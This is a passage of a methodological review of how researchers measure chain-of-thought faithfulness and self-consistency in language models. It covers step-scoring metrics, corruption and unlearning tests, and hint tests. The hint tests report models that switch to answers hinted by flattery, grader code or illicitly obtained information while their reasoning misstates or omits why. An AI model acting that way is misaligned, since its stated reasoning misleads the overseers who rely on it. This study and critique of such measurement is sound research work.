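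Recent versions of the compositional test use factual questions that require two or more lookups, such as where the director of a certain film was born. *Operadic consistency* (2026) uses three prompts: the full question, the first sub-question, and the second sub-question with the model's answer to the first filled in. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 1,433 questions, with models that include GPT-5.1. According to the rest of its title, decomposition "Helps Models Say 'I Don't Know'", which would make this kind of test useful even if it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

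*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) distinguishes two ways that answering such questions can go wrong. A model may answer both sub-questions correctly but get the full question wrong, or it may get the full question right without being able to answer the sub-questions, perhaps because it remembers the combined fact from training. Both count as disagreement, but only the first is a failure to combine known facts.

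*Operadic consistency* prompts models to answer in a few words with no explanation, so that they answer directly without breaking the question into parts. If a reasoning model does this anyway in its chain of thought, its direct answer comes from the same procedure as its step-by-step answer, and their agreement is less surprising.

The rule for deciding whether two answers match can also be wrong. *Operadic consistency* compares sampled answers by word overlap and, in one version, counts a pair as matching if it scores at least 0.5. "George Washington" and "Martha Washington" share half their words, so they would just pass, while "USA" and "United States" would score 0. Exact matching can reject arithmetic answers that differ only because of rounding. A model that rounds 22/7 to 3.14 before multiplying by 700 gets 2,198, but calculating (22/7) × 700 directly gives 2,200.

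A model that can see its earlier answers may copy them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model works through two to four sub-questions with its previous answers in view, then answers the original question with the last sub-question given as the final reasoning step. This is sensible for the study's aim of improving answers, but it would be too easy as a consistency test because the context almost supplies the conclusion. Chen and colleagues' design is better in this respect because each prompt contains only the substituted value.

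### Models that check their own work

Many automated systems have a model review its own output. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measures what it calls generator-evaluator self-consistency, which is whether a model that has produced something to meet a stated criterion then judges that its output meets it. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to solve the edited question. In another, it writes a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then has to recognise the reasoning as incomplete.

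The study applied 12 such tests to 10 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts from benchmark questions. After correction for chance, agreement averaged 0.89 when models had to produce a valid example of a concept and −0.08 for incomplete reasoning, which is slightly worse than guessing. The verdicts were fairly reliable, since when the researchers ran 200 cases five times each, an average of 92.3% of runs agreed with the most common verdict.

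A failed test does not show whether the model erred in writing the reasoning or in judging it. GPT-5, asked for incomplete reasoning about a girl's knee pain, cited her age, her injury and the location of the tenderness, then judged that its reasoning was not incomplete. The test counts this as inconsistency, although the model may have judged correctly after writing a more complete explanation than it was asked for. The researchers audited 200 outputs for compliance with the instructions, but told the automated checker to look only at format.

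There is also a bias towards "yes", which the paper acknowledges it can't fully separate from consistency. In at least eight of the ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer. A model that always answers "yes" would get a perfect score on those eight, and the correction for chance would not lower that score.

The researchers then compared each model's consistency with how often it reproduced known medical mistakes. They used 215 mistakes that language models had made in simulated consultations and that physicians had confirmed, such as failing to urge a heart patient with chest tightness to get immediate help. They did not test whether consistent models are better or worse at catching these mistakes.

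For each model and medical concept, Y is the share of mistakes reproduced, A is accuracy on medical exam questions and C is self-consistency. The fitted relationship is

log[Y / (1 − Y)] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C.

The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so more consistent models made more of the mistakes. A one-standard-deviation increase in C (0.21) would raise a 40% mistake rate to about 46%.

This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its p-value was 0.036 when the researchers allowed for similarities within each model and each concept. The 440 data points cover 49 concepts, which implies only about nine models, and significance tests with so few groups tend to give p-values that are too low. When the researchers compared concepts within the same model, β₂ fell to 0.147 and was far from significant. Accuracy on the exam questions averaged 90%, so it probably did little to separate the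 models by medical knowledge.

Much of the relationship also depended on the incomplete-reasoning test. Without it, β₂ dropped by 45% to 0.617 and was no longer significant by the stricter calculation. To pass that test, a model has to notice that something is missing, and this skill seems unlikely to make a model leave out safety advice more often. A simpler explanation, which nobody has tested, is that some models are generally readier to say "yes". This would raise their scores on the test, and such models might also be less critical of a patient's own account.

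The study is therefore poor evidence that consistency causes mistakes, but better evidence against choosing a model for its consistency alone, since the more consistent models here were, if anything, worse. Caution also makes sense because a model that applies the same mistaken definition of an emergency when it writes advice and when it reviews it will approve the resulting errors every time. A different model is less likely to share the mistake, as Tan and colleagues found with repeated answers.

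### Scoring the steps of a chain of thought

Other metrics score the text of a finished chain of thought. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found the scoring criteria "highly unstandardized" and sorted them into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility.

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early set of 18 scores. Three of them show the approach. Here h₁ to h_N are the steps, s₁ to s_T are the sentences of the question, p(x, y) is another model's estimate of the probability that x contradicts y, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings.

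- Self-consistency is 1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), taken over all pairs of steps.
- Repetition is [1 − max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)]/2, again over all pairs. Lower scores mean more repetition.
- Faithfulness is the average over steps of [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)]/2. It measures whether each step resembles something in the question, and has nothing to do with what produced the model's answer.

The first score depends on the worst pair of steps, so longer chains have more chances to fail. Suppose the contradiction detector raises a false alarm on 1% of pairs that don't contradict each other, independently for each pair. A flawless chain of five steps has 10 pairs and about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, while a flawless chain of 30 steps has 435 pairs and about a 99% chance. Repetition raises scores instead, as it does for personas in conversation. A chain that copies each sentence of the question once would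 get a perfect faithfulness score, and the repetition score might not catch it, though it would catch a chain that states one sentence 20 times.

Golovneva and colleagues first validated the scores with planted errors. They took correct chains from existing datasets and altered half of them, for example by repeating a step or changing a number. They measured success with Somers' D, a rank correlation. Given one sound chain and one flawed chain, a score with a correlation of D ranks them correctly with probability (1 + D)/2, counting ties as half. Across six datasets, D ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for the best embedding-based scores and from 0.29 to 0.92 for the contradiction scores.

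The second check used errors that expert annotators had marked in chains written by GPT-3-era models. Correlations for the contradiction scores were now between 0.35 and 0.58. These are best cases, because Golovneva and colleagues report the highest correlation over several types of error. Planted errors are evidently easier to find than natural ones. The scores also need recalibrating for each dataset, because a threshold that detected repetition in one would have flagged nearly every chain in another, including the unaltered ones.

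Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, tried to improve on this by splitting each step into premises and a conclusion. A step is correct if its conclusion follows from its premises and contradicts nothing in the question or in earlier conclusions. It is informative if it makes the model's final answer â easier to predict:

gain = log P(â | steps up to i) − log P(â | steps before i).

Each chain gets the score of its worst step. The table shows the correlations with planted errors in one scientific reasoning dataset.

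| Planted error | Best ROSCOE score | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Negated statement | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Swapped text | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Repeated step | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrased step | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.54 | 0.67 |

ReCEval's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of overall quality of only 0.36 on school maths problems and 0.22 on questions about a paragraph. It would therefore rank two reasoning chains of different quality correctly about 68% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

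Padding remained hard to detect. Every step had a positive gain in 72.7% of human-written chains, but also in 36.4% of chains with a planted repetition. A rule that rejected any chain with an uninformative step would therefore reject more than a quarter of the good chains and accept more than a third of the padded ones. On the maths problems, ROSCOE's contradiction scores best matched human labels of repetition, with a correlation of 0.98, although repeating a sentence contradicts nothing. This may be because very few of the chains contained any repetition. Whatever the reason, a high correlation with one kind of error does not show that a score detects that kind of error specifically.

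Results also depend on what counts as a step. When Prasad and colleagues treated each sentence as a step, the correlation for swapped text was 0.38 in their development data. It fell to 0.28 when each claim was a step and to 0.13 when the whole chain was one. The choice matters more for current reasoning models, which write much longer chains and often try an approach, reject it and start again. A score based on the worst pair penalises a model that writes "x = 4", finds an error and concludes "x = 5", because the two statements contradict each other, even though the correction is desirable.

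*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It finds step boundaries from words that commonly open a new step, then maps which steps depend on which, so that a chain can branch and merge. A contradiction score could use such a map to compare only steps on the same branch. The score would still depend only on the text, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a sound chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

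## Corrupting the written reasoning

To test whether a model uses its chain of thought, researchers corrupt the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 408, adds 96 and answers 504, then changing 408 to 418 should change the answer to 514. An answer that stays at 504 suggests the model didn't need that step. But the answer may also stay the same because the question was easy or the edit was harmless, and it may change for reasons unrelated to the reasoning.

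### Four tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In their illustration of the tests, a model asked to calculate 5! writes it out as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, states that the product is 120, and answers 120.

| Test | Reasoning the model sees | Its answer | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Only the first line | 50 | Reasoning written after the answer was settled |
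| Adding mistakes | The product is given as 100 | 100 | Reasoning written after the answer was settled |
| Paraphrasing | The same steps, reworded | 120 | Information hidden in the wording |
| Filler tokens | Rows of dots | 100 | Useful computation that the text doesn't reveal |

This model passes all four tests. In the first two, an unchanged answer would suggest post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes to fit a conclusion it would have reached anyway. The other two compare accuracy. If the model became less accurate when the steps were reworded, the original wording would have carried information that a human reader would miss. If dots made it more accurate than answering immediately, the extra processing alone would be helping, and the written steps might not describe it. Each test can rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent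 record of how the model reasons.

In the mistake test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the tested model continues from there. The paraphrasing test rewords only the beginning of the reasoning, because the last steps almost always state the answer.

For early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain after each sentence and plot how often the answer matches the one from the full chain. If the answer was settled from the start, the line stays at 100% and there is no area above it. The area over the curve (AOC) therefore measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. With Mₙ(u) as the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction u of an n-step chain, and wₙ as the share of chains with n steps,

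AOC = Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ [1 − Mₙ(u)] du.

Suppose all chains have four steps, and the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% as the steps are restored one at a time. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AOC of 0.30. The mistake test has a similar score, based on where in the chain the mistake occurs.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains of reasoning per question. The chains averaged four sentences. Using dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed it. These results come from a 2023 model and may not hold for newer ones. The table shows the results of the other two tests.

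| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
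| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

LogiQA has the second-highest scores even though reasoning improved accuracy on it by only one point, so a model can evidently depend on reasoning that barely improves its accuracy.

### Questions the model can answer anyway

Across the eight tasks, early-answering AOC tends to be lower where the model is more accurate without reasoning (the rank correlation is about −0.92). On ARC-Easy, the model is right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so the two sets of answers must agree at least 92% of the time, and damaging the reasoning can't change many of them. This doesn't show the reasoning is unfaithful, because a student who knows 12 × 12 by heart may still work it out on paper, and smudging the paper wouldn't change the answer.

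This makes it hard to interpret one of the paper's best-known findings, that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. Larger models may just need the reasoning less. A reader of *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a forum post about the work, raised this problem and suggested measuring faithfulness at a given level of performance.

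Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models, all now obsolete. Some of the weakest models also kept the same answer very often, but only because they tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided U, the share of unchanged answers, by N, the share of questions on which a model picks the same letter again after the options are shuffled. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in U but 74% in U/N. They concluded that how often reasoning changes answers is a poor measure of faithfulness.

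The conclusion is sound, but the correction produces some of that correlation by itself. With four options, a model that always picks "A" has U = 1 and N = 1, so its U/N is 1. A model that is always right also has U = 1, but shuffling moves the right option to a different letter three times out of four, so its N is 0.25 and its U/N is 4. A random guesser has a U/N of 1. U/N therefore tends to rise with accuracy even if the models use their reasoning in the same way.

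A later filler test has the same weakness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This amounts to asking the question without reasoning, so a model that already knows the answer fails the test.

The usual remedy is a *question-only control*, in which the model answers without any reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) proposes interpreting a corruption test only if the model is significantly more accurate with the reasoning than with the question alone. Qwen2.5-3B clearly passed this control on 100 school maths problems, answering 97% correctly with a worked solution and 6% without one. On 60 harder synthetic problems, it answered 18% correctly with a worked solution and 8% without one. That difference was not significant, so corruption results for this model on those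 problems are difficult to interpret.

The control applies to the average, so a dataset can pass even if the model can answer some of its questions without reasoning. Reporting results separately for the questions that the model gets wrong without reasoning would help, but those results would still not show how faithful the reasoning is on easy questions.

Human labels give the opposite relationship between accuracy and faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic scores with annotators' judgments of whether reasoning was faithful. Of the chains that annotators labelled unfaithful, 69% led to wrong answers. Checking only whether the answer was wrong ranked an unfaithful chain above a faithful one with a probability of 0.696, and no purpose-built metric did better. Among chains with wrong answers, none of those metrics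 did detectably better than chance. However, the annotators may have been grading plausibility rather than faithfulness, a risk Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

### The answer line

Worked solutions to school maths problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia gave models solutions like these with the first, middle or last third corrupted, for example by swapping plus and minus or raising numbers by one. Garcia then removed only the answer line and repeated the test. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly.

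| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third costs 76 points with the answer line and 4 points without it. From the first column alone, a researcher might conclude that the last steps do nearly all the work, but most of the drop comes from corrupting the stated answer. (Garcia reports the 76-point drop for both a sample of 100 problems and a matched set of 300, so it is unclear how many problems it rests on. The effect is too large for this to matter much.)

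In another experiment, the 3B model was right 95% of the time with wrong steps and a correct answer line, and 40% of the time with correct steps and a wrong answer line. Garcia concludes that the answer text matters far more than the reasoning. The reasoning still matters when the two conflict, since accuracy with a wrong answer line fell from 40% to 2% when the steps were also wrong.

The *conflicting-answer test* gives a model correct reasoning steps followed by a line with a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B gave that wrong answer in 63% of trials, Mistral-7B in 98% and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. Larger models did so less often, with rates of 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

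These figures exaggerate the decline, because the smaller models were given a more strongly worded wrong answer. With the same wording for every model, the rate was 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, 6% for the 14B version and 1% for the 32B version, so the effect does shrink as models get larger. But at 14B, corrupting the last third still caused a 17-point drop with the answer line and only a 2-point drop without it. A model that can resist a wrong answer may therefore still give misleading results in a corruption test. Garcia didn't test models above 32 billion parameters. Today's leading models would probably ignore the wrong line, but many faithfulness studies use small open models.

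Copying the stated answer isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning, because a model given a finished solution and asked for the final answer can reasonably read it off the last line. Where the stated answer appears also affects how often a model copies it. When Garcia put the wrong answer in a header before the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

Models also seem to need the steps when they write the solution themselves. Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 27% after three steps and 56% with the full solution. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% after one step. A test on finished solutions can therefore miss how much the steps mattered while the model was writing them.

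Garcia describes the first experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but in the original mistake test, the model rewrites everything after the mistake, usually including the answer line. That largely avoids the problem unless the mistake is in the last sentence. The early answering test is more vulnerable to it, because cutting the last sentence usually removes the stated answer.

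Garcia proposes three prerequisites for corruption studies:

1. Run a question-only control to show that the model needs the reasoning.
2. Record where the reasoning states the answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all the results.

Removing the answer line can cause its own problems. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but accuracy on uncorrupted solutions was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the original line.

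### Perturbation strength

If an edit doesn't affect the argument, the model should keep its answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning chain about what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove. Changing "bacon is a type of meat" to "bacon is a type of vegetable" introduces an absurd mistake, but the rest of the reasoning still holds.

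They rate the strength of an edit from 0 to 3:

- **0:** The edit doesn't interfere with the reasoning.
- **1:** It might interfere, but the original answer still has support.
- **2:** It weakens or removes support for the original answer without clearly supporting another option.
- **3:** It clearly shifts support to another option.

One annotator rated 96 edited chains and 96 edited questions. Gemini 3 Flash, using nearly the same guidelines, gave ratings that correlated with the annotator's at 0.89 for both kinds of edit. Embedding distance, an automatic alternative, had correlations of −0.06 for chains and −0.10 for questions. It measures how much the text changed, regardless of whether the changes matter to the argument.

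The judge's high correlation shows that it can reproduce one person's ratings. A second annotator rated 18 edits of each kind, and the two annotators agreed reasonably well on the chains overall (kappa 0.65), but much less on chains the first had rated 1 or 2 (kappa 0.19). The scale therefore separates harmless edits from decisive ones much more reliably than it ranks those in between.

Le and colleagues then used the judge to rate an existing collection of chains from four small models on four datasets, each edited to contain a mistake in one step. More than half of the edits in every dataset were weak (rated 0 or 1). For most models, fewer than 10% were rated 3. Many of the unchanged answers that earlier researchers counted against these models were therefore probably the right response.

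To take strength into account, Le and colleagues calculate the flip rate FR(s), the share of edits of strength s that change the answer. *Responsive self-consistency* is FR(3), which should be high. *Robust self-consistency* concerns FR(0), which should be low. Their overall score is the difference,

FR(3) − FR(0).

A model scores 0 if it never changes its answer or if it changes it after every edit. The table shows the overall scores on ARC-Challenge, in percentage points.

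| Model | Edits to the reasoning | Edits to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.2 | 51.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 24.7 | 68.5 |

Llama 3-8B ranks last for edits to the reasoning and first for edits to the question. Le and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing models only on the same type of edit. Edits to the question generally changed more answers than edits to the reasoning, including many that should have stayed the same. FR(0) was often above 20% for questions but stayed close to zero for reasoning. One model correctly answered that a litre of feathers has less mass than a litre of iron nails, but when the question changed to two litres of nails, it answered that the feathers had more mass.

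The other two confounds may explain part of the difference between the two types of edit. The collection includes only questions that the models answered the same way with and without reasoning, so the models may not have needed the reasoning. An edited chain also keeps all its other steps, which often include the original answer. Many of the strongest edits may have changed the stated answer, in which case FR(3) would partly measure whether the model copies that answer. Few edits had strength 3, so those flip rates are also less certain.

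### Length and content

Cutting a chain short could change the answer either by removing content or by leaving the model with fewer tokens to process before it answers. To separate these effects, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, repeatedly sampled answers to the same question from each of 25 models. They then paired chains that an LLM judged to follow the same plan, with the longer chain in each pair having at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

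On a set of competition maths problems, 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate with the longer chains, so the extra length made almost no difference. Five models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 were 1.9 points more accurate. When the plans were not matched, longer chains had appeared to lower accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, probably because the model wrote more on problems that were hard for it.

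Wang and Reid also looked at what the longer chains added. Checking the work distinguished pairs in which the longer chain did better from those in which it did worse, both in the DeepSeek-trained models and in the other reasoning models. Restating or elaborating on a step didn't distinguish them.

A second set of experiments used concise and verbose rewrites of the chains, intended to preserve the reasoning, with the numbers hidden so that models couldn't copy the answer. The verbose versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, although many of the individual results were compatible with no effect.

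In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid padded concise chains with fluent but irrelevant text. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, while real reasoning of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version. They conclude that content matters rather than length. This fits Lanham and colleagues' result with dots, although Wang and Reid cite earlier work in which specially trained models benefited from filler.

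So when cutting a chain changes the answer, the lost content is the more likely cause. Checking also complicates the mistake test, because a model that continues from a planted error may notice it, correct it and reach the original answer. The test would count that as post-hoc reasoning, even though the model read the steps carefully enough to find the error. Researchers could look for explicit corrections in the continued reasoning and count those cases separately.

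### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a fact from the written reasoning doesn't delete it from the model, which may still know it. Bentham and colleagues suggested altering the knowledge in the model's weights instead. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, developed a method for doing so. It has four steps:

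1. The model writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. They train a copy of the model to make the content words of one sentence less likely, while limiting changes to its other output.
3. The copy answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning.
4. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model, and count the chain as faithful if unlearning any sentence changes the answer.

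They can also rank the sentences by how much unlearning each one lowers the probability of the original answer.

This is informative only if the training removes the target sentence without damaging the rest of the model. In four small models, training reduced the sentence's probability by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. The models kept 95% to 99% of their answers to other questions from the same dataset, and their accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points.

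Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains. It changed more answers than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues conclude that corrupting the text may underestimate faithfulness. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because Le and colleagues later found that most of the inserted mistakes were weak.

Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound. If the answer doesn't change, the chain could still be faithful, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another valid route to the answer. But the score can also be too high. On OpenBookQA, unlearning a sentence changed 3.9% of Llama 3.2-3B's answers to other questions. Chains had about five sentences, so if those side effects were independent, they alone would make about 18% of chains count as faithful (1 − 0.961⁵). The actual figure was much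 higher, at 69%, but longer chains still have more chances to pass. Bentham and colleagues proposed a comparison with altering random parameters, which would help to measure this effect.

Another problem is that some sentences state the answer. Unlearning "the bacon will be blackened" could make that answer less likely even if the model never used the rest of its reasoning. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, unlearning the sentence that stated the answer lowered the answer's probability, and so did unlearning two sentences of background information. A simple check would be to report the score with sentences that state the answer excluded.

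When unlearning changed the answer, the model usually wrote different reasoning too. GPT-4o mini judged that the new chain supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases it checked. This suggests that unlearning affects more than the final choice of letter, although the model could also have settled on a different answer first and then written reasoning to fit it.

People are poor judges of which steps matter by this measure. Participants rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning. This fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, although noise may also have contributed to the low correlation.

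The method is most useful where corrupting the text fails, on questions the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. If unlearning a relevant fact changes the answer and unlearning unrelated sentences does not, the model probably relied on that fact. The method is less suitable for arithmetic, where a step is a calculation rather than a stored fact, so Tutek and colleagues avoided such tasks. They also tested only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and they measured the answer it gave without reasoning. Their results therefore don't show how a model uses its chain of thought on problems it can't solve without one.

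## Whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint

A model can depend on every step of its written reasoning and still not mention what led it to reason that way. Suppose a chemistry question includes the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and a model that would otherwise answer C writes a page of chemistry that ends in B. Corrupting the chemistry might well change the answer, so the model could pass a corruption test even though the page never mentions the professor's opinion. Researchers use hints like this remark to test for such omissions.

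### The hint test

The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The researcher adds a hint that favours a wrong answer, and the model answers again in a new conversation.
3. The researcher keeps the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and counts how many of their chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

The acknowledgment rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. It is the same measure as the counterfactual test's score, except that it uses a hint instead of an adjective and checks reasoning that comes before the answer. A hint has the advantage of favouring one particular answer, so a switch to that answer is fairly good evidence that the hint caused it.

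The evidence is weaker when few answers switch, because an unsure model may change its answer after any edit, and a random change on a four-option question has a one-in-three chance of landing on the hinted option. In one experiment in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, black squares marked the suggested option. Llama 3.3-70B switched to that option on only six of 500 science questions, few enough that chance could explain the switches. None of the six chains acknowledged the squares, but the squares may not have influenced those answers. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by accident. It also uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

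The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which found that models rarely mentioned the prompt features that had biased their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models and reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, but the 39% figure is a good example of a result that depends on how researchers count.

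### Mention and dependence

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, kept the chains of thought fixed and changed only the method of counting. Twelve open models, with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 498 exam and science questions with five kinds of hint. An authority might suggest an answer (sycophancy), or the prompt might claim that the model had given that answer before (consistency). The answer could also appear in data attached to the question (metadata), in grading code (grader), or in information that the model was not supposed to have (unethical). The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young classified all of them in three ways:

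- A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the cases it missed, found one in 82.6%. The vote could only raise the rate.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

(Young's separate figures for each hint type imply about 82% for the word search alone, so the 74.4% may be wrong.)

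Young attributes the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. In one typical pattern, a model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes, "I also arrive at B." The word search counts this as an acknowledgment, but the Sonnet judge does not, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for its answer. The table compares the Sonnet judge with the search and vote combined. The "only" columns count chains that one method accepted and the other rejected.

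| Hint | Cases | Search and vote | Sonnet judge | Only search and vote | Only Sonnet judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

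For sycophancy, the two methods disagreed almost entirely in one direction. The Sonnet judge rejected 883 chains that the search and vote had accepted, and accepted only 2 that they had rejected. Kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance, but given how often each method found an acknowledgment, it could not have exceeded about 0.064 even if every chain the judge accepted had also passed the search and vote. The low kappa therefore reflects a stricter standard applied to the same evidence, as Young argues, rather than random disagreement.

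That explanation works less well for the other hints. Across all five types, the Sonnet judge found dependence in 722 cases where the search and vote had found no acknowledgment. A stricter standard can't produce such cases. In Young's metadata example, a model writes that answer D fits "the expected format", and the judge treats this as an allusion to the metadata, which seems generous. The judge may have caught real paraphrases in other cases, but Young had no human labels to check against, so we don't know how many of the 722 are errors.

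Young regards mention and dependence as equally defensible readings of faithfulness. Dependence seems the better reading if faithfulness means reporting what produced the answer. In every case in the data, the model changed its answer to the hinted one, so a model that writes "I also arrive at B" after its own careful analysis is probably misdescribing what happened. Mention is still useful to an auditor who only wants a warning that the prompt contained a hint.

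A mention is also much more likely to occur by accident. A model that starts every chain by restating the prompt would acknowledge every hint in this sense, just as a copied question passes the counterfactual test. One control is to count mentions when the model saw the hint but kept its own answer. If models mention the professor just as often when they ignore the suggestion, the 97.3% measures a habit of restating the prompt. Young classified only the cases in which the model switched, so this comparison is missing.

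A word search can therefore err in both directions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses a word search and describes its acknowledgment rates as conservative lower bounds because the search may miss subtle acknowledgments. The rates are lower bounds on how often the reasoning mentions the hint, but not on how often it says the answer depended on the hint, because the search also counts passing references unrelated to the stated reason for the answer.

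### Rankings that change with the classifier

The choice of standard also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the search and vote, with 98.9%, but seventh under the stricter Sonnet judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Sycophancy hints probably explain much of Qwen's drop. In Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), the judge accepted only 24.2% of Qwen's chains for that type of hint. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to establish how closely they agree.

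The mix of hints adds a confound that no classifier can remove. A model's overall acknowledgment rate counts only the hints that changed its answer, and models acknowledge some types of hint far more often than others. Suppose a model matches the Sonnet judge's average rates of 79.4% for unethical hints and 53.9% for sycophancy. Its overall rate is 74% if four-fifths of its switches come from unethical hints, but 59% if four-fifths come from sycophancy, even though its rate for each type is the same in both cases. Researchers who compare models should report the rate for each type of hint or weight the types equally.

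For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured an acknowledgment rate of 94.8% with the search and vote and 74.8% with the Sonnet judge, compared with the earlier 39%. The studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the classifiers, but the gap is a good reason not to compare acknowledgment rates across papers.

### Silence as incompleteness

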